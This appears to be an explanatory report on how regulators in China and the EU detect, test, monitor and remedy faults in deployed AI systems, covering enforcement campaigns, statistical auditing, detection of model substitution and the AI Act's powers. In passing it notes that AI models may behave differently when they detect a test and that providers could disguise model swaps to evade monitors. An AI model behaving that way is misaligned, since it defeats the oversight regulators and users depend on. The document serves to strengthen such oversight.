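A regulator can look for faults itself instead of waiting for someone else to notice them. In spring 2025, China's National Cybersecurity Information Center named 35 apps that had collected personal data illegally, including the chatbots Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi. It had found all of them on one app store within a month, according to the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025).

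The CAC's campaign against abuses in AI applications was far larger. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) reported that the regulator announced the campaign on 30 April 2026 and planned to run it for four months in two phases. The first phase targeted problems with the services themselves: missing filings, weak safety reviews, unsafe training data, poor labelling of AI-generated content, and data poisoning, in which someone plants false or harmful material for a model to learn from. The second targeted what people made with AI, including false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation, content that harms minors, and networks of fake accounts.

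Local offices did much of the work. Beijing's combined four methods, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026).

1. Platforms inspected themselves. This costs the regulator little and can reach material that outsiders cannot see, but a platform may overlook its own faults.
2. Officials carried out routine patrols of what was online. They can catch anything visible, such as a missing label, but can look at only a small part of the market.
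3. Technical screening covered more products. Software is good at finding known patterns and poor at finding new ones.
4. Officials checked specific leads. This takes the most effort per case and works only if somebody supplies good leads.

Starting with self-inspection makes sense in principle, because companies clear up the obvious cases at their own expense and officials can save their time for the difficult ones. But no breakdown of Beijing's results by method is available, so it is unclear whether self-inspection turned up anything serious or whether most of the cases came from the later steps.

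Guangdong combined technical patrols with manual review and company visits. Zhejiang had companies run frequent regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work. Huawei began checking filings and labels in its app store. In the second phase, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo also retested samples of apps already in their stores. App stores are useful places to search because a single store can check the products of thousands of developers, but it cannot check services that people use through a website.

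In June the CAC opened a public reporting portal for the campaign, with a hotline, a website, an app and social media accounts. GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area"*, a translation of the notice, lists fourteen categories of complaint. Seven concern services, such as missing filings, inadequate filtering and badly managed open-source models, and seven concern content. An ordinary user can spot a missing label but is unlikely to know that somebody has poisoned the training data. The categories are broader than the EU's complaint form in one respect, since the Polish poison centre could have reported its chatbot under inadequate filtering without working out which law the provider had broken.

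Xinhua published the first phase's results in July. The second phase's results appeared in September in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

| Action | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, apps and other products dealt with | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |
| Items of content removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts dealt with | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
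| AI-related goods taken off sale | Over 1,300 | No figure |
| Open-source datasets removed | 9 | No figure |

"Dealt with" is deliberately vague because the Chinese statement uses a broader verb than "removed", *chuzhi*, which can also cover lesser measures. The English summary in MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) says that the authorities removed all 14,000 products, but some may have stayed on the market after their providers corrected them.

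These totals measure how much the authorities did but do not show how much risk remained. A removed video counts as one item however many people had watched it, and its maker may have posted it again. The totals also do not show how many removals were mistakes. The number of products fell sharply between the phases while the number of accounts nearly doubled, but this is not evidence that products had become safer, because the CAC had moved its attention from services to content.

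The campaign's totals are also hard to compare with the previous year's. A similar campaign in spring 2025 dealt with over 3,500 products and removed more than 960,000 items in about two months, according to CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The first phase in 2026 reached about four times as many products. The increase may reflect more violations, more products to check, a wider definition of a violation or more searching. To find out whether risk had fallen, the CAC could have run the same checks on random samples of products before and after the campaign and published the share that failed each time.

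The campaign also aimed to control what people say. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists among its targets distorted versions of classic literature and "digital swill", meaning low-grade material with muddled logic, harmful values or distorted cultural narratives. The first examples in the September announcement are accounts that used AI to rework *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West*, changing the characters and inventing lurid plots to attract viewers. Many countries would treat such videos as parody or bad taste. The announcement also includes fake disaster footage and chatbot characters that produced sexual material harmful to minors, which regulators almost anywhere would want to find. The totals combine all of these, so they do not show how many of the 5.61 million items endangered anyone.

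### Choosing which reports to investigate

An authority with several working channels soon has too many reports. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) expect the problem to grow. They cite the OECD's monitor, which recorded about 20 AI incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and 844 in its peak month in early 2024. Their middle forecast for 2030 is around 1,000 a month. Some of that growth may reflect press interest, but the exact number does not affect their main question, which is how an overloaded authority should choose among reports.

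They built a simulation in which an authority receives reports from three sources. On average, the public sends 25 a month, organised crowdsourcing projects such as public contests to break a model's safeguards send 12, and experts send 5. Each report has a cost, which stands for the time and expertise needed to deal with it. It also has an accessibility score between 0 and 1, for how easily someone could run into the problem or exploit it, and a figure for potential damage. The authority combines the last two:

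priority = log(1 + accessibility × damage)

The logarithm keeps a few extreme cases from dominating the ranking. Suppose a public complaint has an accessibility of 0.7 and damage of 150. Its priority is log(106), or about 4.7. An expert warning with an accessibility of 0.3 and damage of 1,500 has a priority of log(451), or about 6.1. The potential damage is ten times as great, but the priority is only about 30 per cent higher.

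The authority can handle only half of the average workload, and it chooses reports under one of four policies:

- first come, first served;
- random choice;
- highest priority first;
- priority combined with variety, which also gives weight to covering different kinds of risk.

Cebrian and colleagues ran each policy 100 times over a simulated 15 months, using the first three months to set the authority's capacity. The last column of the table shows the authority's efficiency, calculated as average damage divided by average cost.

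| Policy | Average cost of a handled report | Average potential damage | Damage per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 8.60 | 181 | 21 |
| Random | 8.17 | 205 | 25 |
| Highest priority | 11.18 | 559 | 50 |
| Priority with variety | 9.67 | 458 | 47 |

Both policies that use priority address far more damage than the two that ignore it. They also handle costlier reports, so with the same budget, an authority that always takes the highest-priority report handles roughly a quarter fewer than one that works through the queue in order, and more people get no response. Adding variety reduces the damage addressed per unit of cost by only about 5 per cent, which seems worthwhile for an authority that is unsure whether it has ranked the risks correctly.

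The size of these gains depends on the researchers' assumptions. The priority score includes damage, so a policy that selects for priority also selects for damage. The researchers also assumed that experts' reports involve much greater damage than the public's. In the simulation, every report is true and unrelated to the others. In reality, some complaints are mistaken, and ten complaints about the same fault are a single case, though the repetition suggests that the fault is real.

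Ranking reports by score alone gives too little weight to cost. In the simulation, a typical expert report costs about 20 units and a typical public complaint about 4.5, so officials could handle four complaints like the one in the example above for about the same cost as the expert warning. Multiplying accessibility by damage gives 450 for the warning and 420 for the four complaints together, so the choice is nearly even. The paper's formula for the priority policy accounts for the budget by selecting the affordable set of reports with the highest total score. But the reports handled under that policy had a high average cost, which suggests that the simulation simply took the highest scores first.

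An authority's choices also affect who reports next. Cebrian and colleagues modelled this by giving each source an incentive to report, which changes every month:

new incentive = old incentive × (1 + speed × (share handled − share expected))

The incentive can range from 0.5 to 1.5. As an illustration, it could start at 1, with a speed of 0.2 and an expectation that officials will handle half of all reports. If officials handle 20 per cent of public complaints, the public's incentive falls by 6 per cent a month and reaches the minimum after a year. If they handle 80 per cent of expert reports, the experts' incentive rises by 6 per cent a month and reaches the maximum after seven months. If the number of reports follows the incentive, public complaints would fall from 25 a month to about 12, while expert reports would rise from 5 to 7 or 8.

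In the model, a problem also becomes rarer when officials deal with reports about it and returns when they neglect it. Under policies that favoured expert reports, security and alignment problems declined, while problems with user experience and content moderation came back. In a real authority, complaints about the neglected problems would fall at the same time, so officials might conclude that they had solved them. Only the public reports those two kinds of problem in the simulation, so no expert would alert officials to the mistake. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is unknown, because real experts have wider interests than the simulated ones and the researchers had no data on how quickly people stop complaining when an authority ignores them.

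Cebrian and colleagues also tested the ranking on WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to April 2024. They treated each of the 152,296 toxic conversations as a report. They based accessibility on the number of turns in the conversation, and both damage and cost on scores from software that rates offensive language. Ranking by priority moved the high-scoring cases ahead of the milder ones. A smaller dataset, ToxicChat, gave similar results.

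This shows that the method can sort a very large amount of material, but not that it finds the most dangerous cases. Nobody had complained about these conversations, and offensive language is a poor measure of harm. For example, a polite answer advising someone to mix two dangerous cleaning products would score close to zero for damage and go to the bottom of the list.

An authority could guard against such errors by spending a fixed share of its time, perhaps a tenth, on complaints chosen at random. If these regularly turned out to have been scored too low, officials would know that the ranking was wrong and could correct it before the public stopped writing in. The AI Office already must give whistleblowers feedback within three to six months, and a similar deadline for replying to ordinary complaints would also help, by giving people a reason to report the next fault they find.

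## How a regulator tests a running system

Once officials have chosen a report to investigate, they need to know whether the fault is real and how often it occurs. The most direct method is to question the live product, because this tests the model together with its filter, instructions and tools. One dangerous answer proves that the fault exists, but a long run of safe answers shows only that it is probably rare for questions like those the officials asked, in the version running that day.

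### The access the Commission can demand

In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) sort auditors by how much of a system they can see. Users and outside researchers have black-box access, meaning they can only enter a question and read the answer. A company's own teams can examine everything, which is called white-box access. Regulators have either white-box access or something in between.

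For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows EU officials to demand as much access as the provider's own employees have. The Commission first adopts a decision stating what kind of access it wants, on what conditions and by when. It may also set a minimum speed and volume for that access. These minimums matter because a test of 30,000 questions would take more than three months through an interface limited to 300 questions a day.

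The regulation lists the kinds of access but not their purposes, so the table gives the most likely use of each in a test.

| Access | What officials can learn |
|---|---|
| Programming interface (API), through which other software sends questions | How the model answers and how often it fails |
| Source code | How the provider's software handles a question before and after it reaches the model |
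| Weights | How an exact copy behaves, which officials can compare with the live service |
| Hosting infrastructure | Which version is running, and whether all users get the same one |
| The system's state during a conversation, with the power to change it | What instructions and data the model received, and how it answers without them |
| Employee-level internal access | How versions and tools that customers never see behave |

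The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the officials' access, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and correct only those answers. With logging off, the provider has no record of its own if it disputes the result, so officials need to keep a complete one.

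Even when officials' access is unlogged, a provider can give them a version of the system that behaves better than the public one. Volkswagen passed emissions tests in a similar way, using software that reduced its cars' emissions during testing. AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Officials should therefore repeat some of their questions through ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers.

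The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can pick them from a standing list, take them directly from its scientific panel or hire them through normal procurement. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. A strict ban would exclude many of the people who know these models best, but without one the Commission has to judge each case. Providers may object in writing to its choice.

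### How many questions a test needs

Officials should decide what counts as a failure before they begin testing. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than others. The developer replied that the system met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score means the same risk in every group (calibration). More data would not have resolved the dispute, because the two sides were measuring different things.

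Suppose officials ask a system 3,000 questions and find no dangerous answers, using an agreed definition of "dangerous". If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting 3,000 safe answers is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent. The officials can therefore rule out failure rates above roughly one in a thousand at 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. If a million people each ask one such question a week, up to about 1,000 of them could still be getting dangerous answers.

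When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of questions gives a rough upper limit on the plausible failure rate. In the invented cleaning-advice case, the chatbot gave no dangerous answers in English, but if the official asked 300 questions, a failure rate of up to 1 per cent would remain plausible. The 4 per cent rate in Polish is also uncertain. With 20 failures in 500 attempts, the true rate could be from about 2.5 to 6 per cent.

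Officials need a large test to find a rare fault. If a system fails once in 10,000 answers on average, they must ask about 30,000 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. With 3,000 questions, the chance is only 26 per cent.

Showing that a rate has not risen slightly above an accepted level can take even more testing. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates that it would take about 23,000 trials on average to distinguish an event rate of 45 per cent from one of 46 per cent with small chances of error. The number of trials grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

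All these figures are valid only if the questions are a random sample of the use that officials care about. Testing thirty thousand rewordings of one question shows almost nothing about how the system answers other questions. The 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions had this problem, because GPT-4's score depended on the mix of prime and composite numbers in the test.

Officials can also search for faults by choosing each question based on the previous answers. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test for this kind of search. The paper defines a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of all use and on which the system's average score falls below a threshold. Finding one shows that the system is not robust. The method sometimes reached a sound conclusion after only 20 observations.

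A pass is harder to interpret, because it shows only that one tester, using one strategy, did not find a failure mode. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that a pass supports a general claim of robustness only if the strategy would eventually find any failure mode that exists, and even then only as the number of questions grows very large. A sensible regulator would search adaptively to find faults and then sample at random to measure how common they are. The failure rate in an adaptive search is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because the tester chooses questions to expose failures.

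### Testing every week without constant false alarms

A single test is soon out of date, so a regulator might repeat it weekly. Statisticians usually accept a 5 per cent chance that a test will show a change when nothing has changed. Over 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93 per cent. The regulator should expect two or three false alarms a year for every product it watches.

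One solution is to make each test stricter. If each weekly test has a false-alarm rate of only 0.1 per cent, the chance of a false alarm over the year is about 5 per cent, but the tests miss smaller changes. The regulator also has to fix the number of tests in advance, which is awkward if it wants to run an extra one after a complaint.

Sequential tests avoid this problem. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies one to the case where a regulator has certified a model and can then access it only through an API. The method treats the evidence as winnings from a series of bets that the model has changed.

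In a simple version, suppose a chatbot used to get 1 per cent of a certain kind of question wrong, and officials bet that the rate has risen to 5 per cent. They start with 1 unit of imaginary money. Each wrong answer multiplies it by 5 (5 per cent divided by 1 per cent), and each right answer multiplies it by 95/99, or about 0.96. If the rate is still 1 per cent, the average multiplier is (0.01 × 5) + (0.99 × 95/99) = 1, so the officials cannot expect to make a profit. In that case, by a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that their money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long they continue.

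The officials can therefore check after every answer and raise an alarm when their money reaches 20 units, while keeping their total risk of a false alarm at or below 5 per cent. Forty right answers in a row would shrink their money to 0.19 units, and three wrong answers would then raise it to 24 and trigger the alarm. If the error rate has risen to 5 per cent, the alarm comes after 70 to 110 questions on average.

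The weakness is that officials have to guess what kind of change to bet on. If the error rate has risen only to 2 per cent, their money will usually dwindle in the long run, and the test may never raise an alarm. To address this, Richter and colleagues train a small neural network on earlier answers to learn how the two versions differ, and use it to place the next bet. They also add a tolerance setting so that a regulator can ignore differences too small to matter.

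Researchers tried the method on three open models, making ten altered versions of each by partly undoing its safety training. Separate software scored the answers for toxicity. For one of the models, Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80 per cent of runs, using up to 2,000 answers. False alarms stayed below 5 per cent. The test needs the assessed version and the current one to answer the same new questions, so a regulator that wants to use it should require the provider to keep the assessed version available.

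A monitor that runs on a stream of conversations for years needs a different guarantee, because the money may have dwindled to almost nothing by the time a change occurs. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) starts a new bet at every step and adds up the winnings. This method controls the average time until a false alarm. With a threshold of 1,000 units, for example, at least 1,000 observations should pass on average before a false alarm. The guarantee is approximate because it relies on a sample of earlier data, although 30 examples were enough in the paper's experiments.

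A monitor designed to detect one kind of change finds it faster than a general monitor does, but may miss other kinds that the general monitor would detect. In tests on three sets of real data, including records from AI software that writes clinical notes, monitors that updated their estimates as data arrived detected changes faster than fixed ones.

### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

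Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the harm it detects is rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 99 per cent of harmful conversations and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 10 million conversations.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
| Flagged | 99 | about 10,000 | about 10,100 |

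Only 99 of the 10,100 alarms, or about 1 per cent, are real. Catching the one harmful conversation the monitor missed would hardly change that share. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag only a hundredth as many harmless conversations.

The monitor is still useful, because harmful conversations are about a thousand times more common among those it flags than among all conversations. A second check with the same accuracy would leave about 108 alarms, 98 of them real. But this works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and two AI models trained on similar data may well flag the same harmless joke. People would then have to review the 10,100 alarms, which would take about 340 hours at two minutes each.

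A provider that reports thousands of alarms may have a safe product and a monitor that raises many false alarms. A regulator should ask how many of the alarms reviewers confirmed and what share of known harmful examples the monitor catches.

### Detecting a change that nobody announced

A regulator may want to know whether a company still serves the model that the regulator assessed. Companies can save money by storing a model's weights less precisely or by sending some questions to a cheaper model. They can also change a model by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse in 2025. Nobody detected the faults for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to one model.

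Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only written answers. The tester puts the same questions to a trusted copy of the model and to the company's service, then compares the answers position by position and measures how often they match:

distance = average match within the trusted answers + average match within the service's answers − 2 × average match between the two

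If 30 per cent of positions match in every comparison, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. If only 25 per cent match between the trusted copy and the service, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1. The tester can judge whether a distance like this is due to chance by shuffling the two sets of answers together many times and recalculating the distance each time.

Using about ten answers to each of 25 questions, the test typically detected 77 per cent of cases in which the researchers had altered a model. They tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Some differed as much as a different model's answers would have. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all its services passed. The researchers disclose the connection and say that no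 provider saw the results before publication.

The test can show that a service no longer matches the reference, but officials then have to find out whether the change made it less safe. On a programming task, the measured distance between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy.

Later methods made constant monitoring affordable. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to the first piece of its reply. They checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. No public record confirms how many of the 37 were real, and the method cannot tell a new model from new hardware. It also works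 only on services that reveal these probabilities, and 23 per cent of the services they could reach did so.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removed that requirement by looking for questions to which a model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two words. When the model is set to always choose its most likely word, even a tiny change in its weights can break the tie. They ask five such questions three times each. If the ties are exact, an unchanged model gives three identical replies to any one question a quarter of the time, but to all five only about once in a thousand. Over 23 days, they found eight lasting changes among 53 services. A public changelog confirmed one, in which the company had redirected requests to a different model.

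These methods work best when a provider changes the whole service. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could mix several models to make substitution harder to detect. Testing is also harder because honest providers use different settings and standing instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for both problems by first adjusting for differences that affect all the answers, then counting individual answers that would still be very surprising from the claimed model.

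API-TAIL wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 7 per cent of the time. When a cheaper or older model supplied a tenth of 200 answers, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two earlier tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, detected no substitutions once the researchers had calibrated them to tolerate the same variation from honest services. But API-TAIL also failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model.

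| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy | Under $1 per audit | Weak against partial substitution |
| Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues | Probabilities from the service | $0.14 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices | Most services do not reveal them |
| Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues | Answers only | $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices | Finds no usable question on about a fifth of services |
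| *API-TAIL* | The model's weights | Under $0.16 per audit, plus computing time | Can miss a close relative of the model |

Outside researchers can run tests that need a model's weights only on openly published models, but the Commission can demand the weights of closed ones. It could also run the checks that need few resources all year and use its stronger powers only after an alarm. Alarms would be most informative when they match no entry in the provider's own list of changes.

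Such checks test the interface that software developers use, which may differ from what the public sees. In July 2025, the faulty instructions reached Grok's account on X through separate software, so monitoring xAI's programming interface would probably have missed them. Models offered by resellers may also differ from the official versions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested "shadow" services that claim to resell access to well-known models and found that one service's "GPT-5" answers differed statistically from the official model's. A regulator that gets complaints about a model should first check that the users were actually using that model.

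### Automated judges

Nobody can read 30,000 answers quickly, so testers often have another AI model grade them. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) used a program called GovLLM to test four small models as judges of legal compliance. The models checked 49 example conversations for problems with transparency, human oversight, privacy, manipulation and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). They answered four yes-or-no questions about each conversation, and Dussert compared their answers with a prepared key.

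Averaged over three versions of the test, agreement ranged from 51.5 to 69.1 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for tossing a coin. Changing only the order of the questions cut the best judge's score on privacy from 77.5 to 52.5 per cent. The worst judge gave coherent reasons for its wrong answers, so an official who checked only whether the explanations made sense would have trusted it. In an early version of the test, the models tended to pass answers whether or not they contained violations.

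Assigning each subject to the judge that had done best on it raised agreement to 72.6 per cent. That gain is probably overstated, because Dussert chose the judges and measured the improvement on the same examples. There were also only nine or ten examples per subject, with margins of error of 15 to 30 percentage points. All four models were small enough to run on a laptop, and larger ones might do much better. The study is a reason to test any judge before relying on it, but it doesn't show that automated judging can't work.

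Officials can use an error-prone automated judge to estimate how common a problem is if they have measured its errors against human reviewers. Suppose the judge catches 80 per cent of bad answers, wrongly flags 3 per cent of good ones, and flags 5 per cent of all answers. The true rate of bad answers is then (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 2.6 per cent. But if the judge's false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 2 to 4 per cent, the estimate ranges from 3.8 down to 1.3 per cent. As faults get rarer, this uncertainty soon exceeds the rate itself.

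Dussert also suggests having a person review an answer when the judges disagree about it, since disagreement may mean that the law is unclear. This uses limited staff time well, but it misses cases where all the judges make the same mistake, so officials should also review a random sample of answers on which the judges agree.

### The privacy objection to reading real conversations

Real conversations can reveal uses that nobody at the regulator has imagined and that invented questions would therefore miss. But reading them intrudes on people's privacy, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages without expecting an official to read it. False alarms make the intrusion worse. In the example above, reviewers would read about 10,000 harmless conversations to find 99 harmful ones. Removing names helps only a little, because the details of someone's story may be enough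 to identify them.

The EU regulation's list of possible kinds of access does not mention users' conversations, though the list is not exhaustive. Experts must keep sensitive information confidential and have security procedures. The Commission may not disclose confidential information that it obtains for its proceedings, except by giving limited access to the company under investigation. These rules reduce the risk of a leak, but someone could still object to an official reading the conversation at all.

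Dussert offers a better reply, which is to run the automated judge on the operator's own computers so that no conversation leaves them. A regulator could then receive only scores and counts. GovLLM works this way, partly because sending conversations to an outside service for checking could conflict with EU limits on transferring personal data abroad.

This solution has two drawbacks. The judges have to run on the operator's equipment, which may mean using smaller and less reliable models. The operator also controls the monitor whose results the regulator receives. Officials could test the monitor by staging harmful conversations through ordinary accounts and checking whether its counts rise. They would still need to read some real conversations to confirm serious alarms, but they could request each one individually and give a reason.

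### What a certificate leaves uncovered

A regulator cannot certify from testing alone that a product will stay safe. Dussert uses "compliance fiction" for the belief that a system that complied when someone assessed it must still comply later. The system may stop complying even if the provider changes nothing, because users may ask new kinds of questions. Singh proves that no finite test, however well designed, can rule out harmful behaviour that begins only after the testing has stopped.

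Asking more questions before certification cannot remove that limit, so regulators have to keep observing the system afterwards. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) divides auditing into audits of the company's procedures, audits of the model before release and audits of the products built on it. Only the product audits are continuous. Officials should keep testing the models too, because providers now update them often after release. Testing a model only before release made sense when it stayed much the same afterwards.

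A certificate would mislead less if it stated its limits. The certificate for the invented chatbot could say that version 12 gave no dangerous answers to 3,000 randomly chosen questions about household chemicals, asked in Polish on 4 May, which rules out a failure rate above 0.1 per cent on that date. It could also say that it lapses if a weekly check detects a change the provider has not explained.

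## What a regulator can order, and how it checks the remedy

After a test confirms a fault, officials still have to decide whether they have found a risk, a breach of the law or a harm. The answer affects what the regulator may do, because each calls for a different response. Any of the three can occur without the other two.

The hypothetical cleaning-advice chatbot gave dangerous answers to Polish users before its provider had broken any rule of the AI Act. Changing the filter was not a breach, so a penalty would be hard to justify, but the filter still needs fixing. A provider that fails to publish the required summary of its training data breaks a rule without causing harm. An order to publish the summary is usually enough, with a fine if the provider refuses. Taking the model off the market would hurt its customers over a missing document. When a user has been injured, the regulator first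 has to prevent another injury and preserve the evidence. It can decide later whether the provider broke a rule, because even a careful provider can have an accident. Courts generally handle compensation.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models follow these distinctions only in part. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk without proving a breach, and it can fine one for a breach that hurt nobody. It has no specific power over small-scale harm, such as a few injuries caused by the chatbot's advice.

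### The EU's powers, step by step

Until August 2026 the AI Office could ask model providers for information but could not require them to answer. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in June that from August providers would have to answer information requests and, where necessary, give access to their models, as Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported.

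The table lists the European Commission's powers over model providers in rough order of severity. These powers come from the AI Act and from the Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, which sets out the procedure.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Main safeguard for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | It needs documents or answers to assess compliance | The request must state its purpose, legal basis and deadline |
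| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The information is insufficient to assess compliance, or officials are investigating a systemic risk | A decision sets the terms of access, and the provider can object to outside experts |
| Order to comply (Article 93) | The provider has not met its general duties, such as those on documentation and copyright | Normally at least ten working days to comment |
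| Order to reduce a risk (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk | Normally at least ten working days to comment |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | The provider of a model with systemic risk offers them | The provider proposes the terms |
| Interim measures (implementing regulation, Article 5) | There is an urgent risk of serious damage and, at first sight, a breach | No explicit right to a hearing beforehand |
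| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Normally at least ten working days to comment |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider has deliberately or negligently broken the rules, given misleading answers, refused access or ignored an order | At least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, access to the file, and review by the EU's Court of Justice |

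An alert from the scientific panel under Article 90 can start the process, but the Commission does not need one. It also does not have to use every power in turn. The Act calls the Article 93 measures "requests", but they work as orders because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

Before it demands information, access or a remedy, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. These talks will normally come before an Article 93 order, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The provider can offer commitments during the talks. If the Commission accepts the commitments, it makes them binding and declares that it has no further grounds for action. This can produce a quick remedy designed by the people who know the model best. But the provider may offer steps it is sure to complete, such as writing a new policy, and avoid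 promising a result it might miss. Officials should therefore accept a commitment only if they can later measure whether it worked.

Interim measures are the fastest of the severe powers. The Commission can impose them before it opens a formal case, and they can include keeping a model off the market, but their legal basis is uncertain. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a response from an association of technology companies, argues that the AI Act and the EU's general product rules allow such measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot add powers to the law it implements. The regulation is based on two provisions of the Act, which let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fining procedures but do not mention interim measures. Article 101 also does not list disobeying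 an interim order as grounds for a fine. A provider would have a serious argument for challenging an interim order in court, so the Commission may prefer an ordinary Article 93 order unless the danger is immediate.

An Article 93 order takes longer because the provider normally has a right to comment first. This right comes from the EU's general product rules, which Article 94 of the Act applies here. They give the provider at least ten working days to comment, but let an authority skip this step when a case is too urgent. Article 93 sets no separate test for recall, but the Commission would still have to show that a milder measure would not be enough, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate.

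Before the Commission fines a provider, it sends its preliminary findings and gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. Once the findings have been sent, the provider can also see the documents they mention, with business secrets blacked out. In principle, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has named in advance can read the full versions.

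A fine can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has five years from the day the conduct ends to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as an information request, restarts the five years, up to a ten-year limit from the day the conduct ended. If a breach ended on 1 May 2027 and the Commission sent a request on 1 March 2030, it would have until 1 March 2035. Further steps could extend that to 1 May 2037 at the latest, not counting time spent in court.

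If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a formal decision. It can reopen the case later, for instance when:

- the measures it requested have not worked;
- the provider has not kept its binding commitments;
- the decision to close relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
- the systemic risks of the model have changed significantly.

These grounds suit a product that keeps changing. If a provider corrected a fault in June and reintroduced it with an update in September, the Commission would not have to start over.

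### From the first requests to possible proceedings

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission had asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data.

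Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office expected companies to have prepared by then, including by working out whether the systemic-risk rules applied to them.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but must not answer it misleadingly, and the Commission can then require an answer by formal decision. The Office seems to be taking a similar approach. According to Euractiv, if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it ignores that too.

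Virkkunen said some providers received none of the first requests because the Commission was already in close contact with them, so the requests did not necessarily go to the companies that worried officials most. In September the Commission confirmed that it was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic but would not say whether either had received a formal request.

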